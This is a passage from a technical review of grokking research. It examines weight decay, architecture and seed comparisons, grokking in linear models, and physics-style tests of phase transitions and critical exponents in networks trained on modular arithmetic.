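Musat illustrates this with a model that predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and is trained only on the example 1 + 1 = 2. If the weights start at (−1, 1), minimizing the loss moves them to about (0, 2), which fits the example but predicts 8 for 3 + 4. Weight decay then moves them along the line $w_1+w_2=2$ towards (1, 1), which adds any two numbers correctly. The gap between the weights shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient, so halving $\lambda$ doubles the delay before the model generalizes.

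The proof assumes squared error, a smooth network, infinitely small steps and weight decay approaching zero. Most grokking experiments violate several of these conditions. In small ReLU networks trained on modular addition, the actual updates were closest to the predicted direction while the network was generalising, which suggests the approximation is still useful.

Mehendale and Chopra's squared-error MLP grokked at about step 12,700 both without weight decay and with a decay of 0.01. The theorem does not cover this case, because the network began to generalise before it had fitted all its training data, and so before it reached zero loss. Weight decay did affect the timing when the same MLP was trained with cross-entropy, where raising the decay from 0.01 to 0.1 moved the onset of grokking from step 10,100 to step 2,300.

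### The dynamics of a single layer

Musat also approximates how one set of weights, $\theta_1$, moves while the remaining weights, $\theta_2$, adapt to it. The approximation assumes that $\theta_2$ is always the best choice for the current $\theta_1$. Then $\theta_1$ follows the gradient of the cost

$$R(\theta_1)=\min_{\theta_2}\left[L(\theta_1,\theta_2)+\lambda\|\theta_1\|^2+\lambda\|\theta_2\|^2\right]$$

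In a two-layer network with more hidden units than training examples, the best second layer has a closed form. Let *H* hold the hidden units' activity on the training inputs and *Y* the target outputs. As decay becomes weak, the cost for the first layer is

$$R(W_1)=\lambda\|W_1\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(Y^\top(HH^\top)^{-1}Y\right)$$

The trace is the squared norm of the smallest second layer that fits the labels, so weight decay on the second layer pushes the first layer towards features that let a small second layer fit them.

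Weight decay can affect weights unevenly, even in a network with one hidden unit. Suppose the unit's activity is $w_1$ and the output $w_1w_2$ must equal 1. The decay penalty is then $\lambda(w_1^2+1/w_1^2)$, which is smallest for positive weights when both equal 1. If the weights start at $w_1=0.5$ and $w_2=2$, the same decay doubles the first and halves the second, while their combined squared norm falls from 4.25 to 2.

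Musat simulated the first layer alone on addition modulo 37, with the second layer recalculated at every step. Training loss was exactly zero throughout, but test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The embedding also formed circles. Slow learning in the first layer is therefore enough to produce a delay, even when the second layer adapts instantly.

### Whether a common pressure counts as a shared mechanism

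Claim 3, that one cause drives all the changes, is compatible with unequal effects as long as blocking the cause blocks the change in every parameter subset. A cause as broad as weight decay, which also acts in the non-grokking controls, meets that standard easily. If all the slow learning happens in the first layer and the other layers only adjust to it, saying that every part shares a mechanism leaves out the most informative fact about the delay, which is that it comes from the first layer.

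It is more useful to ask whether the pressure limits the speed of learning in every part. One way to test this, based on Musat's simulation, is to keep one part at its best values for the current state of the rest. In the simulation, the delay remained when the second layer was always optimal. The complementary experiment would keep the first layer optimal for the current second layer. If the delay disappeared, the first layer would be the bottleneck, and weight decay would be a shared cause that acts through that layer. If the delay remained, slow learning would not be confined to one layer, and the case for a shared mechanism would be stronger.

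### Whether attention waits for the MLP to shrink

Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, propose a specific chain of this kind. A transformer must attend to every position that determines the answer. They argue that the MLP memorises first, which leaves attention with almost no gradient, and that attention can learn only after weight decay has shrunk the MLP. Their central result bounds the gradient for an attention score $\ell_j$:

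$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_j}\right| \le 2L_f\,\|W_V\|\sqrt{2L}$$

Here *L* is the cross-entropy loss and $L_f$ measures how much the MLP's output can change when its input changes. The bound goes to zero as the loss does, so memorisation weakens the signal to attention.

The bound does not establish that learning in attention is delayed until the MLP's norm falls. All gradients in the network are computed from the same output error, so the MLP's gradients shrink too. Under AdamW, much smaller gradients don't necessarily produce much smaller steps. Shrinking the MLP's weights also usually lowers $L_f$, which tightens the bound, so if it revives learning in attention, it must do so by raising the training loss.

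The theory also fits ordinary modular addition poorly, because it concerns long sequences in which only a few positions matter. With the input *a*, *b*, "=", two of the three positions matter. A head that attends equally to all three already gives each number a third of its attention, compared with a half in the theory's ideal distribution. An untrained network may therefore meet the theory's condition on attention from the start.

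Hidajat and colleagues report that a penalty which pulls attention towards the ideal distribution can accelerate grokking. This supports the idea that attention can be a bottleneck, but the penalty acts on attention directly, so it does not test what had delayed the change in attention. A better test would scale down the MLP's weights after memorisation in one group of networks. In a second group, it would leave the weights unchanged and divide the logits by a constant chosen to raise the training loss by the same amount. If attention began to change equally soon in both groups, the higher loss would explain the timing, not the MLP's smaller norm.

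## Comparing architectures, tasks and random seeds

Testing claim 4, that a result holds in other architectures and tasks, requires comparing networks that differ only in architecture. Giving both networks the same settings does not achieve this. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa trained MLPs by gradient descent with momentum and transformers with AdamW. The MLPs grokked with weight decay coefficients between 0.00005 and 0.001, but could not fit their training data at 0.002. The transformers grokked between 0.1 and 5, but not at 0.01. At any single value, at least one of the architectures would appear unable to grok.

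The two coefficients also act on different scales. Each step shrinks the weights by the learning rate times the coefficient, and a momentum of 0.9 multiplies this shrinkage about tenfold. The best coefficients in the two sweeps, 0.001 for the MLP and 5 for the transformer, differ by a factor of 5,000, but the shrinkage per step differs by a factor of only about 17.

The loss and the learning rate also interact. At a learning rate of 0.001, all five of Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs grokked with squared error, but only one of five did with cross-entropy. At 0.01, all five cross-entropy networks grokked, and sooner than the squared-error networks had.

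Published thresholds for the onset of grokking range from 70% to 99% test accuracy, and with a high threshold, a network that grokked can be classed as a failure. One of Manir and Rupa's MLPs passed 99% at step 33,000 but had reached only 99.35% by step 400,000, so with a threshold of 99.5% it would have been classed as never grokking. A slow architecture can also be classed as a failure if it is trained for too few steps. A fairer comparison keeps the data, loss, threshold and number of steps the same, tunes the optimiser and weight decay separately for each architecture, and repeats the chosen settings on new seeds.

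### The gap between a transformer and an MLP

Manir and Rupa first estimated that a transformer's delay on addition modulo 97 was 2.18 times an MLP's. The ratio fell to 1.11 after they corrected the settings, and rose to 1.90 when they gave each architecture its best weight decay. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over five seeds, of the number of steps between 99% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy.

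| Comparison | MLP | Transformer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, corrected settings | 45,600 ± 5,550 | 50,800 ± 22,565 | 1.11 |
| Addition, best weight decay for each | 26,800 ± 6,419 | 50,800 ± 38,745 | 1.90 |
| Multiplication, best weight decay for each | 24,800 ± 3,347 | 35,200 ± 17,470 | 1.42 |

The ratio rose from 1.11 to 1.90 because the MLP became faster; the transformer's mean delay was 50,800 steps in both comparisons. Manir and Rupa treat 1.90 as the definitive figure and say that 1.11 was too low because the transformer's weight decay was suboptimal, but a poorly tuned transformer would have made the gap larger. The transformer's "best" weight decay coefficient had averaged 24,000 steps over three seeds in the sweep, less than half its later average over five. Choosing the best of six settings using three seeds each tends to favor a setting that had lucky seeds.

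Five seeds are too few to show that either architecture is slower when delays vary this much. The ratio of 1.90 reflects a difference of 24,000 steps, with a standard error of about 17,600 steps. In the first comparison, the median transformer was slightly faster than the median MLP, at 42,000 steps against 44,000.

The MLPs and transformers also differ in their optimisers and inputs. No MLP was trained with AdamW, and no transformer with momentum. The MLP adds the embeddings of *a* and *b* before its first layer, so 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 are the same input to it. With 20% of the table used for training, about a fifth of the test pairs appear in the training set in reverse order, and an MLP that has only memorised the training pairs will get those right. This would explain why one MLP's test accuracy stayed at 19.9% during the plateau. Guessing gives 1%, although Manir and Rupa call 19.9% near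 chance. The transformer marks the position of each number, so it still has to learn that the order doesn't matter.

Some of Manir and Rupa's conclusions about depth and activation functions have similar problems. All five of their MLPs with four layers of 256 units failed to grok, which they attribute to depth. But these networks never fitted their training data, and four-layer MLPs with twice the width, a higher learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay grokked with all five seeds. In those networks, GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, shortened the delay 4.3-fold. Mehendale and Chopra found a smaller difference: their MLPs grokked at about step 33,400 with GELU and 44,900 with ReLU.

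The two architectures could show a similar delay and still differ internally. Mehendale and Chopra's transformer narrows to about a tenth of its directions as it groks, while their MLP does not. Adding LayerNorm to Truong's transformer moved most of the embedding's compression to after the onset.

### Critical weight decay

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, used AdamW with the same learning rate for every architecture, which removes the largest difference in Manir and Rupa's comparison. For each architecture, Verma trained networks at a range of weight decay coefficients and fitted a curve to the share that grokked. The critical weight decay is the coefficient at which the curve reaches one half. Besides transformers and an MLP, the study includes an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads its input one symbol at a time) and Mamba (a newer sequence model that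 also works without attention).

| Network | Runs that grokked | Critical weight decay | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, addition (main runs) | 140 of 210 | 0.0158 | 0.0109–0.0200 |
| Transformer, four operations | 102 of 140 | 0.0077 | 0.0056–0.0106 |
| Larger transformer, four operations | 82 of 140 | 0.0128 | 0.0076–0.0194 |
| Mamba, addition | 46 of 70 | 0.0144 | 0.0106–0.0159 |
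| LSTM, addition | 22 of 70 | 0.0365 | 0.0299–0.0473 |
| MLP, addition | 13 of 70 | 0.0511 | 0.0495–0.0591 |

The MLP needed three to seven times as much weight decay as the transformers, depending on the transformer estimate. In Manir and Rupa's sweeps, the MLP's best weight decay coefficient was 5,000 times smaller than the transformer's, so the order reverses once both architectures use the same optimiser.

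The first two rows come from transformers of the same size, but their intervals don't overlap. They differ in the tasks and coefficients tested, which was enough to change the estimate twofold. This evidence doesn't distinguish Mamba from the transformers. The LSTM and MLP lie above all three transformer intervals, which makes a real difference more likely, but the networks also differ in size. The LSTM has 7.7 million parameters, about nine times as many as the smaller transformer.

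A critical weight decay also depends on how long the networks train. If the delay is inversely proportional to the coefficient, doubling the number of steps would let networks with half the weight decay grok, and the critical value would fall by half. The MLP's high critical value may therefore mean only that it groks slowly, not that it needs stronger weight decay. With longer training, however, a study that records only final accuracy may miss networks that grokked and then lost accuracy. When Verma trained 20 transformers for 20,000 epochs, 16 kept their accuracy to the end.

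### How much depends on the seed

Near such a threshold, a single run is weak evidence about an architecture or a task. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) studied this in a transformer with 11,856 parameters, small enough to train hundreds of times. Ootani trained the network first on a little English text, then on arithmetic with moduli up to 10. A run counted as grokking if its best accuracy on unseen examples reached 70%.

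On addition modulo 10, 20% of runs grokked without weight decay, 27% with a coefficient of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and none with 1. A claim that a network groks addition therefore needs to include the share of runs that grokked and the weight decay used.

The amount of training data similarly affected comparisons between tasks. With 2,000 examples of $ab+cd$, all ten runs grokked modulo 8 but only four did modulo 10. Replacing the formula with $(a+b)(c+d)$ changed each count by at most one. With 3,000 examples, at least nine of ten runs grokked in every case, so the modulus no longer seemed to matter. Finding out whether one task needs more data than another requires measuring each over a range of dataset sizes.

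Ootani also changed the number of processor threads while keeping the starting weights, data and batch order the same. The number of threads can change the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round each sum, a different order can change the last digits. Going from one thread to four changed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds. One network's accuracy fell from 80% to zero, and another's rose from 25% to 100%. The overall rate barely changed, from 74 of 300 runs to 81. Switching from a processor to a graphics card changed 19 of 100 outcomes, again with almost no effect on the total.

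Many of the interventions on single matrices used five seeds. Starting a treated run and a control run from the same seed does not ensure that any difference comes from the treatment, because rounding can also change the outcome. At a rate of 49 in 300, rounding alone would change at least one of five outcomes 59% of the time. A useful control would apply an intervention that should do nothing, such as changing the number of threads, and measure how often outcomes differ anyway.

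Ootani's results are more relevant to whether a network generalises than to how long it takes. During the transition, training accuracy was only a few tenths higher than accuracy on unseen examples, so many of these runs lack the long plateau that defines grokking elsewhere. Larger networks trained well above their critical weight decay may also be much less sensitive to rounding.

### Why seeds agree in function and differ in weights

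Comparing random seeds keeps the architecture, task and settings the same. Mehendale and Chopra compared 15 MLPs that had all learned addition modulo 97. For each pair of networks, they compared the 60 strongest input-space directions of the first weight matrix. These overlapped no more than random subspaces do, with a mean cosine of 0.466 compared with 0.487 for random subspaces. The strongest frequencies also differed between networks.

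They then tested whether one network could use another's hidden layer. If $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ hold the hidden units' activity in networks *A* and *B* on *A*'s training inputs, they found the rotation *R* (reflections allowed) that minimises

$$\|Z_A R - Z_B\|$$

They applied *R* to *A*'s activity on its test inputs and passed the result to *B*'s output matrix.

| Source of the hidden activity | Rotation | Test accuracy |
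|---|---|---|
| Another grokked seed | None | 1.0% |
| Another grokked seed | Random | 0.9% |
| Another grokked seed | Fitted | 95.8% |
| Untrained network | Fitted | 0.6% |
| Network trained on random labels | Fitted | 0.7% |
| Network that grokked multiplication | Fitted | 1.4% |

The controls are needed because a rotation in 128 dimensions has 8,128 adjustable numbers, and a fit that flexible could create a match where none exists. The last three rows failed to match, which shows that this did not happen and that the hidden layers of different seeds share something specific to addition.

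The strongest frequencies differ because the task gives no frequency an advantage. Multiplying every number in the addition table by 5 modulo 97 produces another correct addition table and turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of another. The same works for any multiplier from 1 to 96. The starting weights and the choice of training pairs therefore determine which frequencies become strong.

The phases can differ too. In Gromov's closed-form solution, only the sum of a hidden unit's two input phases affects the wave in *a* + *b* used to compute the output. Take one unit with phases of 0° and 90° and another with phases of 90° and 0°. The first has cosine weights for *a* and sine weights for *b*, and the second has the reverse, so their weight vectors are orthogonal. Both units still produce the same wave in *a* + *b*. Squaring also gives each unit a wave in *a* − *b*, with opposite signs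 in the two units, which the output matrix has to cancel.

This may also explain a result that seems to contradict the successful decoding. Linear CKA, a standard measure of how similar two representations are, was 0.096 between grokked seeds, lower than the 0.142 between two untrained networks. Rotation doesn't change linear CKA, so it should have been high if the seeds shared one representation in different orientations, as Mehendale and Chopra conclude. More likely, the seeds share the part of the activity that the output matrix uses, while the rest differs and accounts for much of the variance that CKA measures.

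Tests across seeds can compare when a change occurs, how many directions a matrix needs, or what effect freezing the matrix has. None of these depends on a particular choice of frequencies or phases.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also give all the same answers but compute them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found two algorithms for modular addition, both of which place the numbers on a circle. The clock algorithm is the rotation that Nanda and colleagues described, which multiplies waves to add the two numbers' angles. The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions.

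Suppose *a* lies at 40° and *b* at 80°. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 60°, and doubling this gives the sum, 120°. Numbers at 10° and 110° have the same sum, and their midpoint lies in the same direction, but closer to the centre. In general, for angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint is at distance

$$\left|\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right|$$

from the centre, which is 0.94 for the first pair and 0.64 for the second. If the two numbers lie opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre and gives no direction at all, so the network has to rely on other frequencies for that pair. The strength of a pizza network's answer therefore depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, while a clock's does not. A researcher can use this to tell them apart, but a plot of the embedding would show a circle in both cases.

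Fourier patterns in embeddings are limited evidence of which algorithm a network uses. Manir and Rupa found that five frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's Fourier power in a transformer and about 75% in two MLPs, and they call sparse Fourier representations universal in networks that grok modular addition. But their MLPs receive only the sum of the two embeddings, which is where the pizza algorithm starts, so they may not use the same algorithm as the transformer. Ootani's small transformer did not place its digits on a clean circle, even in runs that generalised.

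Even so, a common pressure such as weight decay could slowly favour the clock in one network and the pizza in another.

### Grokking outside neural networks

Grokking also occurs in models so simple that we can calculate why the delay arises. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it occurs in ridge regression, which fits a linear function and penalises large weights. When the model has more features than training examples, some directions in weight space have no effect on the training predictions. Gradient descent fits the training data using the other directions. Only weight decay changes the part of the weights that the data leave free:

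$$\theta_\perp(t) = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,\theta_\perp(0)$$

Until this part has decayed, its random starting values make the predictions for new inputs inaccurate. In one example, with 100 training examples, 1,000 features, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the formulas predict that the training error falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps and the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. Halving the weight decay doubles the second number of steps but doesn't change the first.

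In another linear model, weight decay plays no part. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied regression with fewer input dimensions than training examples, so that the data determine every weight. Some directions vary little across the training inputs, however, and their weights learn slowly. If *r* is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of examples, the losses late in training are related by

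$$L_{test} \approx \frac{L_{train}}{(1-\sqrt{r})^2}$$

At *r* = 0.9, the test loss is about 380 times the training loss, and both fall smoothly. Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct when its error is below a fixed threshold. The test loss takes much longer than the training loss to fall low enough for high accuracy, so test accuracy rises late even though nothing new happens in the model at that point. With a learning rate of 0.01, their formula gives a delay of about 56,000 steps at *r* = 0.9 and 41 steps at *r* = 0.1.

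Researchers who plot only accuracy could mistake this effect for a transition. The effect can't fully explain grokking in modular addition, because the test loss in Nanda and colleagues' transformer also stays flat and then drops.

Miller and colleagues needed special conditions to produce grokking in linear regression, with two training points and starting weights that favoured irrelevant inputs. Grokking occurred more readily in Gaussian process classifiers, which predict from the similarity between inputs and have only a few adjustable settings. Neither model grokked without a penalty on complexity. Miller and colleagues suggest that grokking is possible wherever a search balances error against complexity. They do not claim that every case works this way, and Levi and colleagues' model does not, since it groks with no penalty.

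Grokking does not require gradient descent either. Xu, Vardi and Safran note that Mallinar and colleagues (2025) found it in recursive feature machines trained on modular arithmetic. These models alternate between fitting the training data with a kernel method and reweighting the input features by how strongly the fitted function depends on them.

### One learning curve, several causes

Ridge regression and Levi and colleagues' model have similar learning curves, but the cause is weights that the data leave free in the first and weights that the data determine only weakly in the second. Similar curves also have different causes in Gning and Dohmatob's model. Two neural networks with the same curve could also be generalising late for different reasons.

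Someone who believes in a shared mechanism can accept all this and still argue that grokking in neural networks may have one cause, because linear models with fixed features cannot learn new features, and many explanations of grokking treat feature learning as essential. This argument is reasonable, but so far the common cause is only a possibility. Supporting it would require identifying a cause and showing that it affects the delay in different networks as predicted.

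Weight decay is the obvious candidate for a shared mechanism. Xu, Vardi and Safran trained a two-layer ReLU network and found that the grokking delay depended on weight decay, sample size and initialisation much as it does in ridge regression. Manir and Rupa trained networks with 512 units per layer in five configurations, including transformers and MLPs, and found that the root-mean-square weight at the onset of grokking was between 0.016 and 0.025 in all five. They take this as evidence of a common threshold. But they ran each configuration only once, and the root-mean-square weight had almost levelled off by the onset, so any event late in training would have occurred at a similar value.

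Notsawo and colleagues (2025) showed that grokking also occurs when a penalty that favours sparse or low-rank weights replaces weight decay. According to Xu, Vardi and Safran, that 2025 analysis gives an early phase that minimises the loss and a later phase, driven by the penalty, that lasts for a time proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. The candidate for a shared cause would then broaden from weight decay to any weak preference among solutions that already fit the data. This broader candidate predicts less about the weights. A preference for sparsity need not lower a matrix's rank, so two networks could have the same kind of cause and different signatures.

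We can check the predicted timing without matching the coefficients of different architectures. If the delay is proportional to $1/\lambda$, the delay times $\lambda$ should be the same at every setting within one architecture. The table lists this product for Manir and Rupa's sweeps, with three seeds per setting.

| Network | Weight decay $\lambda$ | Mean delay | $\lambda$ × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
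| MLP | 0.0001 | 220,000 | 22 |
| MLP | 0.0005 | 45,333 | 23 |
| MLP | 0.001 | 25,333 | 25 |
| Transformer | 0.1 | 202,667 | 20,267 |
| Transformer | 0.5 | 35,333 | 17,667 |
| Transformer | 1 | 44,000 | 44,000 |
| Transformer | 2 | 65,333 | 130,667 |
| Transformer | 5 | 24,000 | 120,000 |

The MLP's delay follows the prediction closely over a tenfold range of weight decay. The transformer's delay follows it for weight decay between 0.1 and 0.5 but no longer falls steadily above 0.5, which suggests that something other than weight decay then limits the speed of grokking. So both architectures respond to weak decay in the same way, despite their different optimisers.

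Mehendale and Chopra's squared-error MLP groks just as early without weight decay, contrary to the prediction. Raising the weight decay coefficient to 0.1 delayed the onset by only about 700 steps. Weight decay therefore cannot cause the delay in every neural network, although it may in many. A single cause would also have to explain this MLP. The move from lazy to rich training is a candidate because it does not require weight decay. To test it, researchers could scale the outputs of this MLP and of a transformer trained with weight decay, using Kumar and colleagues' method, and check whether both delays change.

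## Testing for universality in the physicist's sense

Claim 5, that different systems share critical exponents, is universality in the physicist's sense. Systems that share these exponents form a *universality class*, however different their parts are. Water at the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable has the same exponents as a simple magnet that is losing its magnetism. A transformer and an MLP would be in the same class if the same exponents described how they grok.

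### Why one steep curve is not enough

A *phase transition* is a change in large-scale behaviour that becomes perfectly sharp as the system grows without limit. An *order parameter* is a number that is small on one side of the transition and large on the other, such as the magnetisation of a magnet. No experiment has an infinite system, so physicists use *finite-size scaling*: they measure the order parameter at several sizes *L* and check how the change sharpens. Near a continuous transition its width shrinks as

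$$\text{width} \propto L^{-1/\nu}$$

where $\nu$ is a *critical exponent*. Other exponents describe how the order parameter and its fluctuations behave.

A steep curve at one system size is not enough to establish a transition. For example, the order parameters of two hypothetical systems could both rise over a width of 0.100 at size 50.

| Size | Width, transition with $\nu$ = 1 | Width, smooth crossover |
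|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| 200 | 0.025 | 0.052 |
| 400 | 0.013 | 0.050 |

The curves are identical at size 50, and only the larger sizes show that the second system stays smooth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, notes that grokking experiments usually have no such limit built in. It also recommends an order parameter other than test accuracy, because a jump in accuracy alone may be a property of the benchmark.

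### The modulus as system size

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues use the modulus *p* as the system size. Raising *p* enlarges the addition table and leaves the network, a two-layer transformer, unchanged. Their order parameter comes from the network's hidden activity on held-out pairs:

$$m = \ln\frac{\text{variance in the five strongest directions}}{\text{variance in all the others}}$$

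*m* is 0 when the five strongest directions hold half the variance and 2.2 when they hold 90%. Bi and colleagues trained networks from 50 seeds at each combination of 13 primes (53 to 251) and ten training fractions (0.15 to 0.80). They then ran a finer sweep of six primes (149 to 397) at 11 fractions between 0.36 and 0.46.

The rise in *m* with the training fraction became steeper as *p* grew. To locate the boundary, they computed a version of the Binder cumulant, a standard tool for this purpose, from averages over seeds:

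$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}$$

Multiplying every *m* by the same factor leaves *U* unchanged, so *U* reflects the shape of the distribution of *m* across seeds. At a critical point, that shape should not depend on size, so the *U* curves for different primes should cross at one training fraction. They crossed near 0.390 in the coarse sweep and near 0.418 in the finer one, and the spread of the crossings fell from 0.057 to 0.019.

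The variance of *m* across seeds gives a further test, because its peak keeps growing with *p* at a true transition but levels off in a smooth crossover. Bi and colleagues fitted the peaks with a two-parameter power law and a two-parameter saturating curve, $A(1-e^{-bp})$. They compared the fits by AIC, a score that penalises error and extra parameters. The power law's AIC was lower by 11.4 in the coarse sweep and 16.8 in the finer one. If each prime contributes one peak, a difference of 16.8 over six primes means that the saturating curve had about 16 times the squared error of the power law.

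This is the most careful evidence that grokking involves a transition, but the comparison rules out less than the score suggests. The saturating curve cannot grow faster than in proportion to *p*, so it would fit poorly if the peak grew faster than that between 149 and 397, even if the peak levelled off at larger primes. Bi and colleagues describe the comparison as a test against a simple saturating curve, not against every possible crossover.

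The crossings also depend on where *m* has its zero. If half the seeds have *m* = 1 and half have *m* = 3, then *U* is 0.45, but adding 2 to every value raises it to 0.59. A magnet's order parameter has a natural zero, whereas this one is zero wherever five directions happen to hold half the variance. Counting three directions instead of five gave consistent crossings, while counting ten made the separation less clear.

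More importantly for grokking, *m* is an average over the end of training, and the transition appears as the amount of data varies. It therefore separates training fractions at which networks reach an ordered state within 40,000 steps from those at which they do not, and does not describe the late jump within a single run. Its position may also depend on the training budget, since a network that would grok at step 60,000 counts as disordered. If addition were as sensitive to the amount of data as Power and colleagues' permutation task, doubling the budget would move the transition to a training fraction about two percentage points lower. A fixed number of steps also gives networks fewer passes through the data at larger primes. With batches of 512 and a training fraction of 0.4, 40,000 steps amount to about 18,000 passes at *p* = 53 and 325 at *p* = 397.

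In the original sweeps, the boundary was at 0.465 for subtraction, 0.431 for multiplication and 0.411 for addition. Universality allows these differences, just as liquids with the same critical exponents can boil at different temperatures. Different exponents would count against it, but Bi and colleagues could not measure them reliably. Their estimates of $1/\nu$ for addition ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which primes they compared. At 0.5, doubling *p* narrows the transition by 29%, and at 3.0 by 88%. Bi and colleagues leave open the exponents, the dependence on architecture and whether universality holds across operations.

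### Continuous or first-order

Critical exponents define universality classes for continuous transitions. At a first-order transition, such as water boiling at ordinary pressure, two states coexist and the system jumps between them. It is therefore hard to assign grokking to a class without knowing whether it is a continuous or a first-order transition.

Bi and colleagues found conflicting evidence for a first-order transition. They extrapolated the lowest value of *U* to infinite *p*, where a clearly negative value suggests such a transition, and got 0.001 ± 0.157 in the coarse sweep and −0.67 ± 0.11 in the finer one. Coexisting states should also divide the seeds into two groups, but the distributions had a single peak. A few unusual seeds could explain the negative value. For example, if 45 seeds had *m* = 1 and five had *m* = 4, *U* would be −0.41, even though five outliers would hardly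 count as a second phase.

Theory does not settle the question either. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) derives a state after grokking that resembles the mixed phase following a first-order transition. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) attributes the delay to a barrier in the loss, which a network stuck in a poorer solution crosses only when noise from small batches carries it over. The theory predicts that the logarithm of the escape time grows in proportion to batch size divided by learning rate, and a straight line fitted the results from deep linear networks well ($R^2$ = 0.991).

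Ersoy and Wiesner created the trap deliberately, by starting from weights trained under stronger regularisation. The same network took 5,500 epochs to converge from those weights, but only about ten from a random start. The experiment shows that a trap can cause a delay, but not that ordinary training on modular addition leads into one. Nanda and colleagues' transformers grokked without the batch noise that could have helped them escape a trap. Ersoy and Wiesner allow that "grokking" may cover several mechanisms.

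### Whether exponents agree across systems

Exact exponents exist for some very simple models. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, solved a linear classifier that learns to separate two classes of points. In one version, the points fill two balls in *n* dimensions, and the test error reaches zero at a time $t_0$ as

$$E \propto (t_0-t)^{(n+1)/2}$$

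The exponent is 2 in three dimensions and 5 in nine dimensions. Žunkovič and Ilievski also solved a one-dimensional model with a different distribution of points, where the exponent is 1. So no single exponent describes everything called grokking. There could still be several universality classes, since a magnet's class also depends on its dimension.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the fullest set of exponents for a neural network in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*. They adapted the renormalisation group, a method that repeatedly merges neighbouring parts of a system and follows how the interactions change. Their network was a two-layer MLP with 500 squaring units, trained on addition modulo 97.

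1. For each pair of hidden units, they calculated how strongly changes in the two units' squared norms interact in the loss.
2. They arranged the units in a line so that strongly coupled ones lay close together.
3. They merged neighbours in pairs, which left 250 blocks, and compared the average coupling between nearest and second-nearest neighbours before and after.
4. They repeated this for 65 combinations of training epoch and weight decay and fitted a linear map from the old couplings to the new ones.

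The map stretches differences in couplings by factors of 1.57 and 1.62. Because merging halves the length of the line, the second factor gives $\nu = 1/\log_2 1.62 \approx 1.44$. Together the two factors determine all five exponents in the table. Chen and colleagues also estimated each exponent directly from training runs.

| Exponent | What it describes | By merging units | Direct fit | Data for the direct fit |
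|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | Growth in the variance of the loss before the transition | 0.556 | 0.549 | Epochs 107–133 |
| $\beta$ | Change in the squared weight norm afterwards | 0.503 | 0.545 | Epochs 180–256 |
| $\gamma$ | Fall in the variance of that norm afterwards | 0.438 | 0.480 | Epochs 153–171 |
| $\nu$ | Narrowing of the transition as *p* grows | 1.444 | 1.400 | Seven moduli |
| $\delta$ | Response of the norm to weight decay | 1.870 | 2.001 | Epoch 145 |

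The two columns differ by 1.2 to 9.7%. They compare two methods on one task and one type of network, so their agreement does not test universality. The estimate of $\nu$ falls within the range that Bi and colleagues found, but that range is wide enough to include almost any value. Also, Chen and colleagues vary training time, while Bi and colleagues vary the amount of data.

The agreement is less secure than it looks. The fit of the linear map gives a weight of 1 to one of the 65 points, 0.21 to its neighbours in time and 0.05 to its neighbours in weight decay. By the usual measure, this is equivalent to about 2.3 equally weighted points, fewer than the three unknowns in each row of the map. The formulas also assume short-range interactions, but the closest pairs of units were coupled only 2.1 times as strongly as the most distant ones. The direct fit for $\beta$ starts 35 epochs after the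 assumed transition at epoch 145, although power laws of this kind should hold close to the transition. The variance of the norm peaks at epoch 118 rather than at the assumed transition.

These runs may not count as grokking under other definitions. All 30 networks in the main experiment reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182, with one gradient step per epoch, so none could meet the minimum delay of 1,000 steps that Liu, Kitouni and colleagues require.

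### Avalanches on a random graph

Wang's two studies directly compare different tasks and architectures. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) introduced a method that draws on a model of earthquakes and applied it to XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) extended the method to modular addition.

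1. Take the gradient of every weight and place the *N* values on the nodes of a random graph.
2. Set a threshold that the largest 10% of the values exceed in magnitude. The nodes above it are active.
3. Each active node gives up 30% of its value, shared equally among its neighbours. A value of 10 with four neighbours falls to 7, and each neighbour receives 0.75.
4. Repeat until no node is active or 20 rounds have passed. The avalanche size *s* is the number of activations over all rounds.
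5. Do this for networks of several widths and fit the largest avalanche of each epoch to $s_{max}\propto N^D$.

If *D* is 1, the avalanche grows in proportion to the network.

| | Modular addition, *p* = 59 | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Transformers of six widths | MLPs of eight widths |
| Weights | 6,635–115,003 | 81–2,001 |
| *D* before grokking | 1.12 ± 0.02 | 0.90 ± 0.02 |
| *D* after grokking | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 1.20 ± 0.02 |
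| *D* for independent Gaussian gradients | 1.00 | 0.99 |

*D* crosses 1 in both tasks, falling in modular addition and rising in XOR. Wang interprets this as attraction towards a shared critical point at *D* = 1.

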